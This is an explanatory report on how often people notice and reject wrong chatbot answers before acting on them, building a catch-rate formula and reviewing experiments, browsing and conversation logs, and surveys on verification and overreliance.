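# How reliably people caught language model errors before acting on them

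## What it means for a reader to catch an error

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in federal court in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that a language model had made up. The lawyers did not know the decisions were fake, and the court sanctioned them in June 2023.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce new text in reply to whatever a person types. Chatbots such as ChatGPT let people use one in a chat window. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. The models make mistakes, including faulty computer code, misleading medical advice and hallucinations, which are plausible but invented or unsupported output, such as a court case that does not exist. A wrong answer in a chat window has no effect outside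 it until somebody acts on it. The first reader, the person who receives the answer and decides whether to use it, may see that it is wrong. This report is about how often first readers did.

Whether readers catch errors matters in AI safety because some researchers attribute part of the safety of chat systems to those readers. Bengio and colleagues contrast systems that only produce text with AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out actions as well as to write. They argue that people can review a text before it has any effect but have fewer chances to intervene before an agent's failure does harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which ranks systems on five levels by how much control the user hands over. At the lowest level, the software only prints the model's output and the human stays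 in control. At the highest, the model writes and runs its own code. They argue that the risk to people rises with the level.

Both arguments count opportunities to intervene, but an opportunity protects people only if the reader takes it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the general point in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. They found that companies offering chatbots disclose that the system can make mistakes and recommend that users check the important parts, but that current products include almost nothing to help users check well. Axios was more optimistic in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), reporting that most chatbot users had learned by then that the output needs a fact-checker. That may be true, but a person who knows that chatbots make mistakes can still miss a false sentence.

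### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on what people do with false answers from chatbots, and distinguishes three things that studies often treat as one. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, whether or not the comparison reveals the error. Reliance is the answer's effect on what the person decides. These don't always go together. A customer in a hurry may suspect an answer and follow it anyway, and another may reject an answer without having found anything wrong with it.

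In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot described a reduced-fare policy for bereaved passengers that did not exist, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The tribunal held the airline responsible. A passenger could have checked the answer by opening another page, but would first have needed a reason to doubt it. Blanchard and colleagues describe two kinds of reason. The output may look implausible, contradict itself or clash with something the reader knows, or it may belong to a category that the reader knows is more error-prone or more harmful when wrong, such as citations, figures, policy terms or medical guidance. A fluent, reasonable-sounding fare policy gives little warning of the first kind. That people scrutinise risky categories more closely remains an assumption, because none of the studies in the review varied the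 category.

All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance. Ten examine only reliance, six also examine verification, two also examine skepticism, and none examines all three. These counts overstate the evidence on false chatbot answers, because they include an experiment in which people solved mazes with simulated advice and another on how far debates with the model GPT-4 shift political opinions.

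Overreliance is accepting model output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the *Mata* brief as an example of overreliance, and stresses that overreliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling. Someone with little trust in a chatbot may still use its answer to save time. One common explanation of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

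A reader catches an error in an output by noticing it in time and not acting on it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents, classes a failure as undetected if nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or people. Judges, editors and code reviewers often find mistakes after that point, but what these later readers find does not count as a catch by the first reader. By this definition, the lawyers in *Mata* caught none of the six fabricated cases.

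### The stages of the check

The catch rate, written c, is the share of the wrong outputs before them that readers catch. Four probabilities determine it:

- k is the chance that the reader recognises the error unaided, from what she already knows or from something odd in the answer.
- v is the chance that she checks the answer when she has not recognised the error unaided.
- d is the chance that the check reveals the error.
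- r is the chance that she does not act on an error she has recognised.

Together they give

c = r × [k + (1 − k) × v × d]

The bracket is the chance of recognising the error by either route. The factor (1 − k) appears because checking can only add errors that the reader did not already recognise. Skepticism has no letter of its own and works mainly through v, since people who doubt an answer have more reason to check it. If readers receive N outputs and a share e of them is wrong, then

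errors acted on = N × e × (1 − c)

In an example with invented numbers, a reader receives 1,000 answers, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. She recognises 10 of the wrong answers unaided (k = 0.2). She checks 12 of the other 40 (v = 0.3) and finds about 7 errors (d = 0.6). She has then recognised about 17 wrong answers, but she uses one or two of them anyway (r = 0.9). Her catch rate is about 31%, and she acts on 34 or 35 of the 50 errors. These include 28 that she never checked and about 5 that she checked without finding the error.

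Raising one number at a time to its maximum shows where the losses come from.

| Change to the example | Catch rate | Errors acted on, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 34.5 |
| r from 0.9 to 1 | 34% | 32.8 |
| d from 0.6 to 1 | 40% | 30.2 |
| v from 0.3 to 1 | 61% | 19.4 |
| k from 0.2 to 1 | 90% | 5.0 |

Unaided recognition has the largest effect, but a reader with k = 1 would have to recognize every error from her own knowledge, and people often ask chatbots about things they do not know. Among the other stages, checking matters most. With a perfect reference source, the reader would catch only about 4 more errors here, because she consults it for fewer than a third of the wrong answers she did not recognize. This ranking depends on the invented numbers. For example, a reader who checked nine answers in ten against a source that revealed only three errors in ten would gain far more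 from a better source than from more checking.

The formula also shows that a study recording only reliance cannot distinguish readers who catch errors in different ways. Suppose r stays at 0.9. A reader who never checks anything but recognises 34% of errors unaided has a catch rate of 31%. A reader who recognises no errors unaided, but checks 57% of answers and finds the error in 60% of those checks, has the same catch rate. Easier access to sources might help the second reader but would not help the first, who never checks.

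The same calculation applies to the safety argument about agents. If an agent carried out the same 1,000 outputs with nobody reading them, all 50 errors would take effect. A reader would prevent N × e × c of them, which is 15 or 16 in the example. That reduction is real, but well short of what the phrase "for humans to review" might suggest.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that as models improve, their remaining errors become harder to detect because the output looks more convincing. In the formula, e and c both fall, but the user can still end up acting on fewer errors. If the error rate in the example dropped from 5% to 2.5%, a reader who caught none of the errors would act on 25, fewer than the 34 or 35 she acted on before. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove that harm is growing, although the gain could be lost if people asked the better model many more questions or if its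 errors were more serious.

This account treats an output as either right or wrong, but answers are often partly right, and as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a user may adopt one claim and not another. The formula then applies to individual claims instead of whole answers, which is harder to measure. The formula also uses averages, although the same person may have a high k in her own field and a k near zero outside it.

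### Why right answers count too

A reader who rejects every answer never acts on an error. If researchers count only what happens to wrong outputs, her catch rate looks perfect, even though in the example she has also rejected 950 correct answers. Strictly speaking, she has caught nothing, because she noticed no errors, but researchers who record only acceptance and rejection cannot distinguish her from a reader who did notice them.

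A false rejection occurs when a reader turns down a correct output. Because correct answers usually outnumber wrong ones, even a low rate of false rejection adds up. A reader who turned down 10% of the correct answers in the example would lose 95 of them, nearly twice the number of errors in the whole batch. False rejections and missed errors may not be equally serious. Turning down a correct answer may lead to ten minutes of searching, while missing an invented citation may lead to a penalty from a judge. Weighing the two kinds of mistake against each other requires a count of both.

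The follow rate is the share of outputs whose answer the reader adopts. Reporting it separately for correct and wrong outputs helps show whether readers can tell them apart. Someone who follows 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones can do so to some degree, while someone who follows 40% of each is only wary. A warning may make people warier without making them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three interventions on 400 people. According to a summary by Blanchard and colleagues, each intervention reduced overreliance in at least some configurations, but reliance generally became no more appropriate.

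Follow rates don't show how often people relied on a model, because someone who agrees with it may already have held the same view. Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer first, then show them the model's answer and count how often they switch. Ibrahim and colleagues think this works for simple choices but poorly for long conversations, where the user refines the question over many turns and there is no single moment when they accept an answer.

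### Four kinds of evidence

Planted-error experiments come closest to measuring c. Researchers put errors into the answers, so they know how many there were to catch, and if they mix in correct answers they can also count false rejections. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which Liu and colleagues inserted plausible misinformation into a model's replies while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. Because researchers choose which errors to plant and how many, the catch rate applies only to errors of that sort, and the error rate e is artificial. Participants who have nothing to lose may also read less carefully than a patient would, or more carefully if they suspect a test.

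Behaviour logs record what people did, such as which sources they opened, what they copied and whether they asked again. Researchers can use them to estimate how often people checked, though logs miss offline checks such as asking a colleague or looking in a book. Logs of ordinary use seldom record which answers were wrong, and without that information researchers can't calculate d or c. Liu and colleagues kept logs inside a planted-error experiment, which is more informative than either method alone. The participants who overrelied heavily copied whole paragraphs, and some visibly hesitated before accepting the misinformation, which an accept-or-reject score would not have shown.

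Surveys can record doubts that don't appear in logs. Researchers can ask people whether they distrust chatbots, how often they think they check, and whether they remember finding a mistake. But surveys can't count missed errors, because people who miss an error don't know they missed it. Satisfaction ratings can't replace that count either. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported a better experience with a search tool built on a language model even when their decisions were less accurate.

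Recorded cases, such as court orders and entries in incident databases, show that somebody with something at stake acted on an error, and often show the consequences, but they do not show how often this happens. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and had three language models label each one, counting it as overreliance only when all three agreed. One of the researchers then validated the labels. This gives overreliance as a share of reported incidents, across AI systems of every kind, not just language models. It does not show what share of wrong answers people acted on, because the database leaves out errors that nobody found and most errors that readers caught in time. *Mata v. Avianca* is also a recorded case, and court dockets do not list lawyers who looked up a false citation and deleted it before filing.

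## How often people checked what a chatbot told them

The chance of checking, v, is the easiest to observe of the four probabilities behind the catch rate, because opening a web page leaves a record. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the six answers, chosen at random, were wrong. Participants could click a button beside the chatbot to open a Google search for the question, and they could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the address of every page they opened.

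The questions were obscure, such as which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot chose the *Anopheles* mosquito, but the correct answer was the Champawat tigress. After each question, participants had to say which option the chatbot had chosen, so the researchers could tell whether they had read its answer.

| What participants used | On at least one of the six questions | On any given question |
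|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 68% | 54–56% |
| Other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary | 41% | 18–25% |
| Any page, ordinary or AI | 72% | 62–64% |
| Further messages to the same chatbot | 40% | 21–24% |
| Any of these | 87% | 69–73% |

If opening any page counts as a check, v was a little over 0.6. This count is generous because the extension also logged the page of search results that the button opened. The median participant opened one ordinary page per question on most of the questions, so many checks may have gone no further than a glance at the search results.

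Few participants were close to the average: 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Those who checked ran their own searches and mostly ignored the links the chatbot supplied with its answers, which accounted for about 1% of the ordinary web pages visited.

### The person or the answer

Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking depends mainly on the person. They built a statistical model of whether a participant would open an ordinary page for a given question, with a separate baseline for each participant and each question. The baselines had a variance of 28.5 between participants, on the model's scale, and zero between questions. This type of model assigns a variance of about 3.3 to chance on a single question, so differences between people accounted for roughly 90% of the variation that the measured predictors left unexplained.

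People showed no detectable difference in how often they checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers (p = 0.92, where a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of an effect). Most participants said they checked on intuition, because an answer sounded wrong, but on average this did not help them pick out the wrong answers.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether a participant opened an ordinary page. The odds were about 93% lower for each standard deviation of additional trust. They were about 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in how hard the participant believed the question was for a chatbot. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so finding three errors may have lowered a participant's trust.

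A larger problem with treating this as a general rule is that all six questions were obscure factual ones with the same small reward, so differences between them could have little effect. The experiment shows that people vary greatly in how often they check answers to similar questions, but it can't show whether the same people would check a recipe as often as a drug dose.

The figure of 0.6 may also be too high for everyday use, since a search button beside the answer encourages people to check. It is harder to tell whether other distortions raised or lowered the figure. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned about the extension, and some who stayed may have looked things up in a separate window to avoid it.

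### Checking without finding the error

When the chatbot's answer was wrong, neither the number of ordinary pages a participant opened (p = 0.59) nor the number of other AI sources (p = 0.33) significantly predicted whether she answered correctly. The result was the same when the analysis used whether she had opened a page instead of how many.

Using other AI sources did predict accuracy when Yazan and colleagues pooled all the answers, right and wrong (p = 0.008), but using ordinary pages still did not. The pooled result probably comes largely from the questions the chatbot got right, where a second AI source may have reassured people who would otherwise have abandoned a correct answer. People who tended to use AI sources were more accurate, but a given participant did no better on the questions where she used them more than usual (p = 0.98). The researchers suggest other AI tools as another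 way to check answers, but their data are equally consistent with people who use several AI tools being better at this kind of question.

The statistical models also give rough estimates for an average participant who used the neutral chatbot (others had a warmer version) and whose first answer from it was wrong. Converted into probabilities, they suggest she would choose the chatbot's answer about 70% of the time when it was right and 44% when it was wrong, so she could tell the two apart to some degree. Rejecting a wrong answer still left two other wrong options, and a separate model estimates that when the chatbot was wrong, she would answer correctly only about 15% of the time. This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 47%.

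Searching helped so little partly because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A participant who searched could therefore easily find the same mistake again. For a question about plant diversity in South America, the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, and a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, the correct answer. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, so a page like that would have confirmed the wrong answer for them. In the formula, d was low for errors that also appear on the web. An invented court case should be easier to catch, because a search for it in a legal database finds nothing.

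The participants also chose when to check. If they opened the most pages on the questions they found hardest, the results would understate the benefit of checking.

### Links that people left alone

In everyday browsing, people seldom opened the sources behind an AI answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to share it. Their Google searches included 12,593 that produced an AI summary on the results page. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

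These figures do not give v. Some of the clicks on ordinary results may have been checks, and some people may have checked by going straight to a site they knew. The comparison between pages with and without a summary is also uneven. Google produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words, and somebody who wants a single fact may click less whether or not a summary appears. Pew Research Center also had to repeat the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and the results may have changed by then. The 1% figure is still striking, because most of the summaries cited at least three sources and people almost never opened them.

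Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found little more interest in references among people whose task was to judge accuracy. They had 12 undergraduates evaluate answers from nine AI systems and recorded what the students did with the references. The students interacted most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Their satisfaction ratings for the answers were mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too small a sample for comparing the nine systems, and the researchers call the study preliminary. They also did not record any checking that did not involve the references.

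### Questions put back to the chatbot

Conversation logs cover far more people, but they contain only what users typed. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations came from two public collections, one of chats users had shared and one of chats they had agreed to donate. A language model classified the replies. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation, and in 28.7% of those the user asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer.

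That percentage differs from v, partly because it includes users who only asked the same chatbot whether it was sure, which brings in no other source. Users who disputed an answer may have recognised the error unaided or looked it up, and the two cases look the same in the log. Users who checked elsewhere and found nothing wrong are counted as accepting the answer. The method also leaves out the last answer in each conversation because nobody replied to it, though it is often the one the user left with. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's "checking" and "challenging" labels, but Biswas and Lin did not measure how many such replies the model missed.

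Scrutiny was concentrated in some conversations here too. In conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most skeptical tenth of users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Users questioned or disputed 18% of answers that came right after one they had accepted, compared with 45% of those that came right after one they had disputed. Most of that gap arose because some conversations contained more scrutiny throughout.

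However, only about a fifth of the variation was between conversations, and most of it was between turns within a conversation. This figure and the 90% from the experiment use different scales, and one describes conversations while the other describes people, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about treating checking as a fixed trait. The wording of the answer explained little of the user's reaction. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, features such as hedges, refusals and links predicted the reaction with a score of 0.55, while the topic, purpose and stage of the conversation scored 0.59.

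Users who wanted to check an answer often had no link to open. Biswas and Lin found a web address in 1.3% of the relevant answers, although their software flagged 32% as appealing to research, experts or some other authority. The software was right about two times in three, but even allowing for its errors, far more answers appealed to an authority than included a web address. The saved records may lack some links that users saw on screen.

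For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used its own models to classify 9,830 Claude conversations from one week. In about 12% of them, Claude produced something like a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations gave more instructions but did less visible checking. The share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower than in other conversations, and the share who questioned the model's reasoning was 3.1 points lower. People may have assumed that a polished document was finished. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also have checked outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

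In the same data, users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often when they refined the work over several exchanges as when they did not. Part of the difference may be because longer conversations give users more chances to do so.

### What people say they do

Surveys can capture checks that happen outside the chat, but their results depend heavily on the question. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults in May 2025 who used an AI system at least monthly. The survey listed seven kinds of check, including searching online, reading the chatbot's sources and asking a friend. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports people's broader descriptions of whether they verified what language models told them.

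| Source | Question or statement | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | How often do you "take the following steps to verify the accuracy of a response?" | 94.7% some of the time, 3.9% never, 1.4% always |
| Warren and colleagues | "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" | Average agreement 3.4 out of 5 |
| Warren and colleagues | "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false" | Average agreement 3.1 out of 5 |
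| *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* | Whether people verify the information they receive | 38% always, 51% depending on the situation, 11% not at all |

The share who "always" check is 38% in one study and 1.4% in the other. The samples differ, but the questions probably explain much of the gap. It is much harder for people to say they always verify answers after reading a list of seven specific steps. The list also makes it easier to count as verifying some of the time, because occasionally mentioning an answer to a friend can be enough.

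Recorded behaviour doesn't show whether people overestimate or underestimate how often they check. When Yazan and colleagues asked "How did you decide whether to trust or doubt the chatbot's answers?", only 33 participants said they always checked, far fewer than the 82 who had opened ordinary pages for every question. Nobody had asked them how often they checked, so some who always did may not have mentioned it.

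A widely reported workplace figure comes from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, presented in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% "rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy" and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% figure does not show how often they do so. If a single unchecked answer is enough to count, nearly everyone could still be checking sometimes, and 66% would be low compared with the US survey, where 986 of the 1,000 respondents did not always verify. The two percentages also do not show that unchecked output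 caused the mistakes.

The surveys also suggest that readers notice errors. About 81% of the people Warren and colleagues surveyed said a chatbot had given them false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days. They had found these errors by the time of the survey, though perhaps not before acting on them.

### When skipping the check makes sense

People can have a low v without being careless, because checking takes time, most answers may be right, and some mistakes do almost no harm. In the invented example from the previous section, the reader saw nothing wrong with 990 answers, but 40 of them were wrong. If she checked all 990, she would find the error in 60% of those 40 and act on what she found nine times in ten. This would prevent about 22 errors, or one for every 46 checks. At two minutes a check, preventing each error would take about an hour and a half, which is worthwhile for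 drug doses but not for film recommendations. Checking elsewhere gains her even less when she can judge an answer at a glance, as with a suggested title for an email.

The same reasoning may excuse some of the people who checked nothing in the experiment. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus a bonus of £0.10 a question for accuracy. The hourly rate works out to £0.10 every 29 seconds or so, so a participant who cared only about money had little reason to spend longer than that on a search, even if it was certain to reveal the answer. The 82 who searched every time evidently cared about something else, such as being right or doing what the researchers seemed to want.

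The defence works only if people check more when more is at stake, and most of the evidence that they do is self-reported. Warren and colleagues asked people "What motivates you to double-check AI-generated information?" and let them choose several reasons. Fewer people chose "The subject matter is important or high stakes" (38.9%) than wanting accuracy for themselves (58.5%) or before sharing information with others (52.2%). In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, participants said they checked material for university essays but not simple facts or matters of no personal importance.

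Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer to a gardening, mathematical or medical question. People were skeptical of the medical answers whatever signs of confidence or sources came with them. The studies in the review by Blanchard and colleagues had not varied the category of the answer in this way. But the experiment measured how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answer was, not whether they looked it up.

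The logs give only loose evidence of whether people check more when an error would matter more. In Biswas and Lin's data, 14.0% of longer conversations about technical help and 12.4% of those seeking information fell into the most skeptical group, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. A wrong fact may matter more than an awkward sentence, but it is also easier to dispute, and the researchers did not record the consequences of either for the user. Neither the browsing data nor the search-button experiment varied the stakes, so none of these studies shows people opening more sources when an error would do them more harm.

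Time pressure could weaken such a pattern, since people can be in a rush when they ask a medical question as well as when they look for a recipe. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would click on a source, but probably not if she were in a rush.

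## How often people rejected wrong answers in experiments

In planted-error experiments, researchers decide in advance when the chatbot will be wrong and record whether each person's final answer matches the planted one. They can therefore tell whether people rejected wrong answers, which is seldom possible from browsing logs.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments of this kind. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Their pooled analysis covers 1,372 people, each of whom answered seven short puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In these puzzles, a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some work. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

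A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model was available beside the puzzles. People could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed the final answer themselves. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, 238 people could consult the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those with the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they rejected about one wrong answer in five.

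An Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (Orland, 2026), gave different figures, reporting that people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time. Both figures are in the paper, but they pool all three experiments, including groups that had a time limit or earned money for accuracy. They also leave out the 7.1% of cases in which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but then gave a wrong answer of their own, so the pooled rejection rate is 26.8%. The 19.7% figure counts only rejections that led to the right answer, so its closeness to the 20.2% of wrong answers that people rejected in the first experiment is a coincidence.

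All of these percentages cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, people consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it was set to give a wrong answer, so they followed a planted error on about 42% of all such puzzles. People who didn't consult the chatbot never saw the error, so they avoided it without catching it.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

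People in the first experiment rejected 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones. They could tell the two apart to some degree, but the gap is small. Psychologists often measure this ability with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates it from how ready people are to reject an answer, right or wrong.

The measure assumes that every answer gives the reader some impression of being wrong. Wrong answers tend to give a stronger impression than right ones, but the two overlap, and the reader rejects an answer when the impression is stronger than some cutoff. If the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

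d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Since z(0.202) is −0.83 and z(0.073) is −1.45, d′ is about 0.62. Shown a right and a wrong answer side by side, a reader with a d′ of 0.62 would pick out the wrong one about 67% of the time. A reader with a d′ of 0, who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, would do so 50% of the time by guessing.

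People also rejected few wrong answers because their cutoff was high. With the same d′ and a cutoff halfway between the two peaks, they would have rejected 62% of the wrong answers, but also 38% of the right ones. That would be a poor trade in the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. A reader would reject about 10 wrong answers and 69 right ones at the rates in the experiment, compared with 31 wrong answers and 359 right ones with the halfway cutoff.

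Estimates from the search-button experiment by Yazan and colleagues imply that an average participant rejected about 56% of wrong answers, far more than in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but also about 30% of right ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.7. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but participants in the search-button experiment seem to have been much readier to reject answers than Shaw and Nave's, and only slightly better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Both d′ values may be somewhat too low for a typical individual, because combining people with different cutoffs tends to lower d′.

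### Mistakes people would have made anyway

People would have made some of the errors they copied from the chatbot without it, because the planted error was the mistake that people tend to make alone. The 121 people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with having no chatbot.

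That loss is an average over all the puzzles, including those on which people never consulted the chatbot. If the loss came only from puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, they made 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27, extra mistakes per 100 consultations. People followed the wrong answer in about 80 of those 100, so in roughly 53 they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway. All 80 count as missed errors under the definition used here, because people saw a wrong answer and used it, but only about a third left people worse off than they would have been without a chatbot.

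The chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 14 points when it was wrong. If people had kept using it the same way, it would have raised their overall accuracy unless it was wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles. People who catch few of a model's errors can therefore still make better decisions with it than without it, if it is right often enough.

Shaw and Nave say they observed "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt a chatbot's answer with minimal scrutiny, and they count every followed wrong answer as an instance of it. But some people may have worked at the puzzle, reached the tempting wrong answer themselves and then found that the chatbot agreed. Their final answers would look the same as those of people who copied without thinking, so the 73.2% is a sound measure of how often people followed wrong answers but a weaker measure of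 how often they stopped thinking.

The evidence on confidence fits their interpretation better. People with the chatbot were on average 77% confident in their answers, and people working alone 65%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. Trust in AI was related to following wrong answers, as it was to checking. The odds of following one were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. But Shaw and Nave, like Yazan and colleagues, measured trust only after the task. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment, but the scores did not predict whether people followed the chatbot in the second.

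### Time limits, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, 238 of the 450 participants could earn $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. In both experiments, everyone had the chatbot for all the puzzles except one, which served as the comparison.

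| Group | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | Solved without the chatbot | Solved with it available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 42.4% | 49.6% |
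| Third, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The time limit seems to have hurt people's ability to solve the puzzles more than their willingness to reject an answer. The negative d′ does not show that people with the time limit preferred wrong answers, because Shaw and Nave scored a puzzle as incorrect when time ran out, so some of the apparent rejections may be unfinished answers. The time limit also had no statistically significant effect on how selectively people followed the chatbot (p = 0.10). In the pooled analysis, people with the time limit rejected a wrong answer and replaced it with the right one in only 6.2% of cases. That analysis also implies that they followed about 80% of wrong answers, while the second experiment's results give 72.3%. The two calculations may treat unfinished answers differently, but on either figure people missed most of the errors.

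Payment with feedback had a much larger effect. People in this group rejected more than twice as many wrong answers as the unpaid group, and fewer right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart as well as warier. The unpaid group's rejection rates for wrong and right answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.84).

However, payment and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. The paid group solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a loss of about 19 points. The unpaid group solved 42.4% and 30.7%, a loss of about 12 points. Although the paid group rejected more errors, it had more correct answers of its own to give up, and wrong advice lowered its score by at least as much. Because the same people received both payment and feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

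### When people could say "I don't know"

A reader who cannot tell whether an answer is right can also give no answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how often people did this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose details that people seldom describe online so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always invent an answer. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

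In the experiment with the largest effect, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and people who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. Across the unpaid groups in which the researchers scored accuracy, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. The researchers asked about confidence in only one experiment, where it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. People without AI declined only 17% of the time in that experiment, perhaps because the confidence question encouraged them to guess.

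The last experiment is the closest to reading an answer that is already in front of you, because the advice appeared automatically beside every question. Half of the participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and lost nothing by declining to answer.

| Group in the last experiment | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 34.5% | 27.1% | 38.4% |
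| AI advice, unpaid | 1.2% | 7.2% | 91.6% |
| No AI, paid | 39.3% | 27.1% | 33.6% |
| AI advice, paid | 7.1% | 14.3% | 78.6% |

Among people who saw the advice, payment doubled the share of correct answers, but more than three-quarters of their answers were still wrong. Under the payment rule, the average participant in that group would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for someone without AI and nothing for someone who declined every question. Payment had a similar effect in the previous experiment, where people had to ask for the advice. It raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8% and the share they answered correctly from 11% to 16%. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3 without payment.

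Even the few correct answers are weak evidence that people overruled the advice. In all but the first experiment, the researchers showed people stored answers, three for each question. One of the 18 stored answers said that the turtle was green, and the researchers accepted "green" as correct. Another said that a football team wore white shirts with blue details, and they accepted "white". Someone who copied every answer could therefore have scored between 6% and 11% on average, depending on their wording, and people in the unpaid group scored 7%. The results also do not show how many people rejected the advice and then guessed wrong themselves.

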